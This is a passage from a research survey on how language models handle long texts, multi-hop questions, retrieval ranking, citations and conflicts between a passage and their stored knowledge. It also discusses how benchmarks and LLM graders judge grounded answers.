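| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 (1 million) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 11 | 13 | 13 (1 million) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 16 | 16 | 9 (700,000) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 14 | 13 | 8 (700,000) |
| GLM-5.2 | 1 | 16 | 14 | 8 (1 million) |
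| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 (1 million) |

GPT-5 made almost no errors at any length, though this result covers only these two diets, not landmarks or other encyclopedic facts. Gemini 3 Flash missed some two-hop questions even in the shortest text, so length was not the main cause of its errors. Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, got worse on both types of question as the text grew.

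Another of their tests suggests that length affects Sonnet 4.5 less when words match. The test hides two facts among unrelated one-sentence facts, for example that Himalaya Inc. launched FitBand and that Himalaya Inc. is based in Mumbai. The model must then say which smart wearable came from a company based in Mumbai. Sonnet 4.5 scored 93% to 100% at lengths up to 700,000 characters, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 98% up to a million. However, the filler in this test is not from books, so shared words may not explain the whole difference.

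### What the citations reveal

Asking for citations never lowered Gemini 3 Flash's two-hop score, and raised it from 11 correct answers to 16 at 500,000 characters. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that citing evidence helps a model organise its reasoning. But GPT-5's score fell from 16 to 14 at 10,000 characters, and gpt-oss-120b's fell from 8 to 1.

The wording of the prompts may explain some of these losses. The ordinary prompt allows "strong, logical inferences", but the citation prompt tells the model to use only information from the text and to answer "NA" if the text is not enough. In the single-needle condition, the text never states that Brandade contains fish, so a model that follows the citation prompt literally should answer "NA", just as it should decline to answer the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0.

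Adding a short chain of thought to the citation prompt raised two-hop accuracy by 12.3 points on average. The new prompt also included a note that models might need to infer the answer, which may explain part of the gain.

With two needles, the text states what Brandade contains, and models should cite both sentences. These are the shares of cases in which they did:

| Model | Cited the character's diet | Cited the food's ingredients |
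|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 98.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5% | 85.2% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 21.4% |
| o3-mini | 54.9% | 88.4% |

The sentence about ingredients names the food in the question, while the sentence about the diet shares no key word with the question. o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, scored low on the diet sentence, as one would expect from a model that depends on literal matches. Sonnet 4.5 shows the opposite pattern. It may have left out the ingredients sentence because it had already learned in training that Brandade contains fish. Citations therefore can't establish which sentences a model overlooked or used.

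In the contradictory condition, a model has to reason from a false claim in the passage. For example, given a passage in which falafel contains lamb, it has to conclude that the vegan cannot eat it. Average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 69.2%, and the share of answers with both the right name and the right lines fell from 49.9% to 44.0%. GLM-5.2's accuracy fell from 79% to 72% and Sonnet 4.5's fell by about 16 points, but Gemini 3 Flash, alone among the models, did not lose accuracy.

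With contradiction, the average gap between answering correctly and also citing correctly shrank slightly, from 26.3 points to 25.2, although Banerjee and colleagues say it widened. The false sentences concern different foods (falafel and black coffee instead of Brandade and cappuccino), so the contradiction may not explain the whole drop in accuracy.

### Searching before reading

Many systems do not give a long text to the model at all. A search program first picks out the parts that look relevant, and the model reads only those. In similarity search, an embedding model turns the question and each line of the text into lists of numbers, or vectors. The program then ranks the lines by the cosine of the angle between their vector **d** and the question's vector **q**:

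similarity = (**q** · **d**) / (|**q**| |**d**|).

Embedding retrieval does not require shared words, because texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. But "has been vegan for years" is not close in meaning to "Which character cannot eat Brandade?" They are connected only by the fact that Brandade contains fish, which vegans don't eat. The embedding model computes the needle's vector without the question, so nothing in its input leads it to give that consequence of being vegan much weight.

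Banerjee and colleagues measured how many of the top-ranked lines a system must retrieve so that no test case lacks any of its evidence. The averages over three haystacks are:

| Length of text | Lines in total | One hop | Two hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 characters | 66 | 2 | 10 |
| 100,000 characters | 584 | 10 | 92 |
| 1 million characters | 5,730 | 96 | 890 |

In a text of a million characters, answering the two-hop questions requires retrieving 202,412 characters, nearly nine times as many as the one-hop questions. A system that retrieves only the top ten lines would miss needed evidence in at least some cases. These figures are for the worst case, however, so one awkward sentence can determine the result. The vegan needles ranked lower than the lactose ones, and rewording one of them to remove "he" slightly raised its similarity to the question.

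They compared three ways of ranking lines on one of the million-character texts:

| Ranking method | One hop | Two hops |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 307 lines | 1,061 lines |
| Similarity search | 104 lines | 920 lines |
| Similarity search, then a reranker | 1 line | 149 lines |

Keyword search did worst, as expected, since the needle and the question share so few words. The reranker is a language model that processes the question together with each candidate line, so it can use background knowledge about vegans and fish. It ranked the needle first for every one-hop question, but finding the needle for two-hop questions still took 149 lines.

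Retrieving more lines to make up for a poor ranking can lower scores. *UNREAL* (2026) reports that on NoLiMa, irrelevant text chosen by a search program lowers scores more than the same amount of randomly chosen text, even when the needle is always present. A search program tends to pick text that resembles the question, so the irrelevant text it picks is likely to be misleading.

The problem also occurs with ordinary documents. Banerjee and colleagues tested retrieval on 2,255 questions about news articles, each needing two to four facts. The top ten results contained at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%. On a sample of 50 questions, GPT-5 answered 60% correctly from the top ten results and 86% correctly when given all the needed articles along with 20 others. The second condition guarantees that the evidence is present, so the difference includes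 the full effect of having to find it among 609 articles.

Some retrieval failures are avoidable. In a test on research papers, questions identified a paper by an author's surname or a few words from its title, which the relevant paragraph might not mention. Adding the paper's title to each paragraph before computing the paragraph's vector raised the share of questions with all their evidence in the top ten results from 43.5% to 61.0%.

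## When the passage contradicts what the model knows

Suppose we add a third sentence to the museum guide: "Trajan's empire lasted until 1950." It is false, but a reader answering questions about the guide has to accept it. If we make Question A plural, "Which galleries show coins of an empire that still existed in 1900?", the answer is now both. To reach it, a reader must rely on the guide instead of memory for Rome, but still use memory for the Ottoman Empire, which the guide does not mention.

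| Remembered fact | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| Suleiman ruled the Ottoman Empire | Keep |
| The Ottoman Empire ended in 1922 | Keep |
| Trajan ruled the Roman Empire | Keep |
| No part of the Roman Empire was left in 1900 | Drop |
| The western half fell in 476 and the eastern half in 1453 | Drop at least one of the dates |

Either half could have been the one that lasted until 1950, so the guide doesn't settle which date is wrong.

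A model that names only the third gallery has probably ignored the new sentence, while one that names only the fourth has probably used only that sentence. The old shortcut of ruling out Trajan's gallery now leads to a wrong answer.

### Accepting a false statement

*Locke's Holiday* (Søgaard, 2021) tested whether extractive readers can accept a strange statement when the question requires no outside fact. One text reads "Washington is a number. Boston is a city." Asked what Washington is, the models answered "a city". Søgaard calls this belief bias, a term from psychology for judging a statement by prior beliefs instead of by its logic. Three crowdworkers answered each of 20 handwritten questions of this sort, and all 60 answers were right.

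A program built a larger test of 11,699 items, AUTO-LOCKE, by replacing words in the 20 texts. It drew the subject and the answer at random from WordNet, a database of English words, and filled the remaining places with words related to the subject. One item reads "Ranch is a lobe. Vineyard is an inn." Asked what ranch is, a reading model called NAQANet answered "vineyard".

| Reader | AUTO-LOCKE, exact match | AUTO-LOCKE, F1 | SQuAD 2.0, F1 |
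|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 15.9 | 27.6 | 62.1 |
| ELMo-BiDAF | 30.4 | 34.6 | 62.3 |
| TransformerQA | 26.7 | 39.0 | 89.4 |
| NAQANet | 9.6 | 17.4 | 87.8 |

Søgaard concludes that newer reading models, which do better on ordinary benchmarks, have more belief bias. The scores only partly support this. TransformerQA, which uses RoBERTa, has the best F1 on AUTO-LOCKE and beats the older BiDAF on both measures. NAQANet did worst, but it was trained on DROP and the others on SQuAD 2.0. A safer conclusion is that a large lead on SQuAD 2.0 gave models little or no advantage on these texts.

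It is also unclear how many of the errors came from beliefs. When the program chose all four words at random, NAQANet's exact match on the simplest pattern rose from 15% to 21%. Søgaard attributes most of the remaining errors to the clash with common beliefs. But one of these errors was on "Bondsman is a winning post. Megillah is a giantism", where NAQANet answered that a bondsman is a Megillah, which is not a common belief. The models may have been bad at short, odd sentences. A fairer test would have included the same patterns filled with ordinary facts, but Søgaard reports no scores for such texts.

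Language models from 2026 seldom ignore a passage that contradicts what they know. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, and put a false statement of the answer before each one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Without the false statement, they answered only 52% and 62% of the questions correctly, respectively, so they often had no correct answer to override. But on the best-known third of the topics, both still followed the statement 98.7% of the time.

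The models followed the false statement less often when they had already given their own answer earlier in the conversation. In that case, Claude followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. On the best-known topics, both figures were close to 71%.

### Overriding one fact and recalling another

Yamin and colleagues ask, "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer correctly, the model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the tower is in Paris.

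Some premises in the tests of GPT-4o and GPT-5 contradicted what the models knew. In one prompt, the premise was that excessive rain causes deserts to expand, and the question was whether excessive rain promotes cactus growth. The expected answer is yes, because cacti grow in deserts. Both models scored close to 50% on such questions, no better than guessing, compared with at least 90% when the premise repeated a known fact. They sometimes answered from the premise and sometimes from memory. Fine-tuning helped GPT-4o only slightly on these questions, though it had helped a great deal when the premise stated a new fact.

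Some of these questions may not have a clear answer. A passage that puts Paris in Italy rules out France, because a city can be in only one country. But rain can have many effects, so a passage that says it expands deserts doesn't rule out that too much water kills cacti. A score near 50% therefore may not mean that the models failed to combine the two facts half the time.

Yamin and colleagues suspected that commercial models fall back on memory partly because developers train them to be factually accurate. To remove that influence, they trained small transformers from scratch on a random network of invented facts. The models saw every single fact and some of the two-hop combinations, and training continued until they could work out combinations they had not seen. The researchers then fine-tuned them on questions with a false premise, in equal numbers of three types:

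| What the premise changes | Equivalent question |
|---|---|
| The first hop | If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there? |
| The second hop | If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? |
| Neither hop | If New York were in Canada, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? |

The second type is harder than the first, because the model has to place the tower in Paris before it can tell that the premise matters. But the answer is always the last thing named in the premise, and the models quickly learned the shortcut of repeating it. Fine-tuning taught them to use the premise without teaching them to recognize when it mattered, so they never did well on the third type, where they had to ignore the premise and answer from memory as before.

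As a control, the researchers instead fine-tuned a model to write out both hops of ordinary questions. It reached 100% accuracy, so further training does not by itself erase the stored facts. Mixing the false premises into the original training also worked, bringing accuracy close to 100% on all three types. These networks could therefore learn the skill, but not when it was introduced after the original training and conflicted with what they had already stored. Fine-tuning harmed larger models less consistently. When the premise was irrelevant, it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy but raised GPT-4o's.

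Later tests also find that false facts make multi-hop questions harder. Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026), in *CRiT-QA*, kept the wording of MuSiQue questions but rewrote the passages so that every answer along the chain was an invention. For a question about who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*, the passages would name an invented company and an invented founder. The prompt told models to use only the passages. These are the exact match scores:

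| Passages supplied | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.0 | 59.1 |
| Rewritten with invented answers | 24.8 | 50.9 |
| Rewritten, plus misleading chains | 19.3 | 47.7 |

A language model rewrote the passages, so its mistakes may account for some of the drop. Conflict between the passages and the model's knowledge is still a plausible cause. GPT-5-mini did no worse on SynthWorlds, which renamed everything, when it had all the pages. In CRiT-QA, however, the question still names the real film, which can lead the model to recall the real company.

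Tighidet and colleagues also tested texts in which they had replaced only some of the names and numbers with invented ones. Accuracy fell as the invented share rose toward half, then partly recovered as it approached 100%. This suggests that models have more trouble with familiar things that have unfamiliar properties, like Trajan's empire in the altered guide, than with wholly invented ones. If unfamiliar names were the only difficulty, accuracy would be lowest on the fully invented texts.

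*MIRAGE* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's confidence to decide which source to trust. At each hop of a question, it asks the model how likely its answer is to be true. The estimates were near 1 when new information contradicted a stored fact and near 0 when the model had no stored fact. Confidence therefore shows whether the model remembers something, but not whether that memory is still valid. Oddly, the method keeps the model's own answer when confidence is high, which is when the memory may be out of date. GPT-4o still reached 73.7% accuracy after one edited fact, compared with 52.2% using an earlier method. Some of that gain must come from other parts of the method, which also repairs faulty chains of reasoning.

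### The same conflict in different tasks

Models can accept a passage that names the wrong director almost every time, yet still do badly when a passage states something false about rain. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) offers a way to reconcile such results by keeping the knowledge the same and changing only the task.

They began with questions that have more than one acceptable answer in published sources. A model counted as believing an answer if it gave that answer under several wordings of the question and rejected the alternatives. They then paired each question with three kinds of passage. If a model believes that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, one passage agrees, another plausibly blames the gravity of Mars, and the last blames a dance party. The same passages served in five tasks:

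| Task | Effect of a contradicting passage |
|---|---|
| Copy the sentence that answers the question | Very little |
| Answer from the passage only | Every model did worse. GPT-5.2 lost about 31 points when the passage was implausible |
| Answer from memory only | GPT-5.2 fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the passage was plausible, and to 71.8% when it was not |
| Give both the passage's answer and the remembered one | Every model did worse |
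| Answer from two passages that disagree | GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 F1 with a plausible contradiction and 66.6 with an implausible one |

When the passage contradicted the model's memory, each interfered with tasks that required the other. Measures that push a model toward the passage also interfere with its use of memory. Adding an explanation of why the passage disagreed with the model's belief helped on the second task and hurt on the third. Repeating the passage also helped on the second, and hurt less on the third.

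Jeripity Venkata found that instructions controlled the models' answers much better. All five models in that study followed the false statement essentially every time when told to use only the document, while GPT-5.5 followed it only 6% of the time when told to use its own knowledge. The tasks explain much of the difference. A model that has to name a film's director after reading a sentence that names one only needs to copy, and copying is the one task that conflict barely affected in the work of Sun and colleagues. Their plausible passages were also harder to dismiss, since they came from real sources that supported a different answer. A model that changed its answer after reading one disobeyed the instruction, but it had a reasonable basis for the change.

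### Longer texts give memory more influence

The effect of a conflict also depends on the length of the text. *Harnessing the Unseen* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2025) tested two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each on 300 questions about things for which the model consistently gave one answer. Each question came with a passage that agreed or disagreed with that answer, surrounded by increasing amounts of irrelevant text. The models did better when the passage agreed, and for Llama this advantage grew to as much as 10 points in longer texts. When the passage disagreed, the models answered from memory more often as the text grew longer.

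One explanation is that the models gave the passage less weight. Another is that they missed the relevant sentence, which is more likely in a longer text, and had to answer from memory. Counting which source each answer matches can't separate the two explanations.

The researchers also tried STRING, a change in how models handle word positions that makes evidence in long texts easier to find. It raised scores when the answer was in the text, but lowered them when the text was irrelevant and the model should have answered from memory, because models picked wrong answers out of the text.

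In their last test, the model needs both sources to name the favorite thing of the person who wrote a certain book. It has to remember the author and then find the sentence about that author in a long text. When the text also contained three random facts, Llama 3.1 scored 74.4% with 8 billion parameters and 74.7% with 70 billion. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 went from 77.0% with 7 billion to 98.9% with 72 billion. A larger model therefore doesn't always combine the sources better. On an ordinary needle test, which required no recall, even the small models scored above 98%.

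*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) describes a dataset of real documents retrieved to check claims, in which contradictions with a model's memory were rare. Models rejected these documents less often than artificial tests would suggest, but here too they were less faithful to long documents.

### Should a reader use only the passage?

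All these tests presuppose a right answer, and researchers disagree about what it should be. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, set out how an ideal system would respond to each kind of passage:

| Passage | If the system knows the answer | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| States the true answer | True answer | True answer |
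| States a different answer | The passage's answer | The passage's answer |
| Irrelevant or missing | True answer, from memory | "Unanswerable", or a wrong answer if it has to give one |

One principle is that a relevant passage should always take priority over the model's memory, because the world changes and stored facts go out of date. Adding irrelevant text to a useful passage should not change the model's answer.

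None of the 15 systems came close to this ideal on every measure. Six older models answered 97% to 100% of a set of science questions correctly when they knew the answer and the passage confirmed it. When the passage gave a different answer, they chose it only 63% to 75% of the time. But they also scored only 70% to 79% on questions whose answers they had not known, so conflict with prior knowledge explains only part of the failure. A small language model generated the replacement answers, and some may have been too odd for the models to choose.

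The scheme doesn't cover a passage that supplies one hop and leaves out the next. The altered museum guide gives a different answer for Trajan's empire and none for Suleiman's. A model that applies the rules to each hop separately gets the right result, taking 1950 from the guide and 1922 from memory, but one that applies them to the guide as a whole could end up using only the guide.

Some benchmarks require answers to be supported by the text. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), from Google, a model writes a long answer about a document of up to 32,000 tokens, and the answer counts as accurate only if the document fully supports it. In *C-FAITH* (2025), a Chinese benchmark, question writers must base answers on specific information in the text and avoid assumptions and common-sense inferences. *HalluGuard* (2025) uses a language model to write sample hallucinations, meaning unsupported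 claims, including plausible claims that take outside knowledge to verify.

The best argument for answering strictly from the passage is that people can check the result. Someone who asks about a contract or a patient's record wants to trace every claim to a line in the document. They can't tell a fact from the model's memory apart from an invention, and the fact may be out of date. If the document is private or newer than the model's training data, the model's memory adds little and can easily mislead. A rule without exceptions is also easy to state in a prompt.

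Taken literally, though, the rule forbids ordinary reading. "1922" would count as a hallucination, and so would the inference that a vegan can't eat Brandade, a fish dish. Refusing to make that inference could lead a host to serve the dish to a vegan guest. Some background knowledge is also unavoidable, because a reader needs it to know which ruler "coins struck under Suleiman" refers to.

Strict benchmarks seldom face this problem because their designers exclude such questions. The FACTS prompt writers had instructions to avoid anything that required expert knowledge or mathematical or logical reasoning. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) updated the grading models but kept the same prompts. A high score shows that a model can stay close to a document, but it is little evidence of how the model would handle Question B.

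*HalluHard* (2026) is looser, counting a claim as grounded if either the documents or the model's own knowledge supports it. This allows "1922", but a falsehood the model learned in training would also count as support. *HalluHard* guards against this by making models quote their sources word for word, so that a grader can look them up.

The strict rule suits tasks in which the document is the only authority, such as summarizing a contract. It is a poor default for questions about what a text implies. For those questions, a model should follow the passage wherever it makes a claim, fill the gaps from memory, and make clear which facts it added. Sun and colleagues' results show that the right source depends on the task, so anyone who wants different behavior should specify it in the prompt.

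### Telling background knowledge from invention

The looser rule is harder to enforce, because the grader can no longer reject a claim just for being absent from the passage. Checks from several benchmarks could fit together as follows:

1. Split the answer into single claims.
2. Accept claims that the passage states or that follow from it.
3. Reject claims that it contradicts.
4. For each remaining claim, check whether the answer depends on it and whether an independent source confirms it. If both are true, count it as background knowledge.

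Applied to answers about the altered museum guide, this gives:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The third gallery holds coins struck under Suleiman | Stated |
| Suleiman's empire ended in 1922 | Background knowledge |
| Trajan's empire had fallen by 1900 | Contradicted |
| Suleiman died in 1566 | True but unnecessary |
| The museum bought the Suleiman coins in 1987 | Unsupported detail |
| The Suleiman coins are the most beautiful in the museum | Unsupported opinion |

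The order of the steps matters. A grader that looked for outside confirmation first would find in any encyclopedia that Rome had fallen by 1900, and would accept that claim even though the passage rules it out.

Some of the claims that fail are more serious than others. *HumaniBench* (2025), which tests models on images as well as text, has its grader check claims against the supplied context or common factual knowledge. It treats a trivial extra detail as a minor fault and a major false claim as a serious one. By that standard, Suleiman's date of death should count as a minor fault or none at all. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) separates unsupported details, such as an invented purpose or step in a procedure, from subjective wording such as "cozy" or "popular". It also has a category for cases in which a program seems to have missed a hallucination but the human label is questionable. Background knowledge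 probably causes many such disputes, because people disagree about what counts as inference and what counts as addition.

Questions that the text doesn't answer are another useful way to check whether models rely on memory. Tighidet and colleagues included some, for which the right response was to decline to answer. Models seemed more likely to answer these questions when they were about real people and places than about invented ones, as one would expect if the models relied on memory. But the effect was not statistically reliable, and its direction differed between models.

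### Graders with beliefs of their own

Most of these benchmarks use a language model as the grader, and the grader's own knowledge can also conflict with the reference answer. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge whether answers matched a reference answer, then compared its judgments with people's on 50 examples. Agreement measured by Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.90 between two people and 0.79 between GPT-4o and a person.

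In one of the disputed cases, the question was whether you can treat a toothache at home without seeing a dentist. The passage claimed that most tooth pain needs no dentist and recommended honey with vinegar, sandpaper and motor oil. The reference answer was "Yes". A model repeated the passage's claim and its remedies, and GPT-4o marked this wrong because the advice was dangerous. That was true, but the grader's job was to compare the answer with the reference. A benchmark graded this way would penalize models for following a false passage even when the benchmark's instructions required it.

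The researchers warn that stronger models may be worse graders, because GPT-5.2 held more firm beliefs than the other models they tested. But they did not test GPT-5.2 as a grader, so its difficulties on the other tasks are only indirect evidence.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* combines the verdicts of several models, which should cancel out some of their individual biases but can't cancel out beliefs they share. Every capable model has learned that Rome fell long before 1900, so the whole panel could reject the correct answer to the altered Question A.

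Giving the grader less to judge may work better. Tighidet and colleagues had a model compare short answers about invented people and places with reference answers, and it agreed with human judgment on all 200 examples sampled. The model had no prior knowledge of them to interfere, and it only had to decide whether two short answers meant the same thing. For the museum, that would mean asking whether "galleries three and four" matches "both galleries", without mentioning Trajan.
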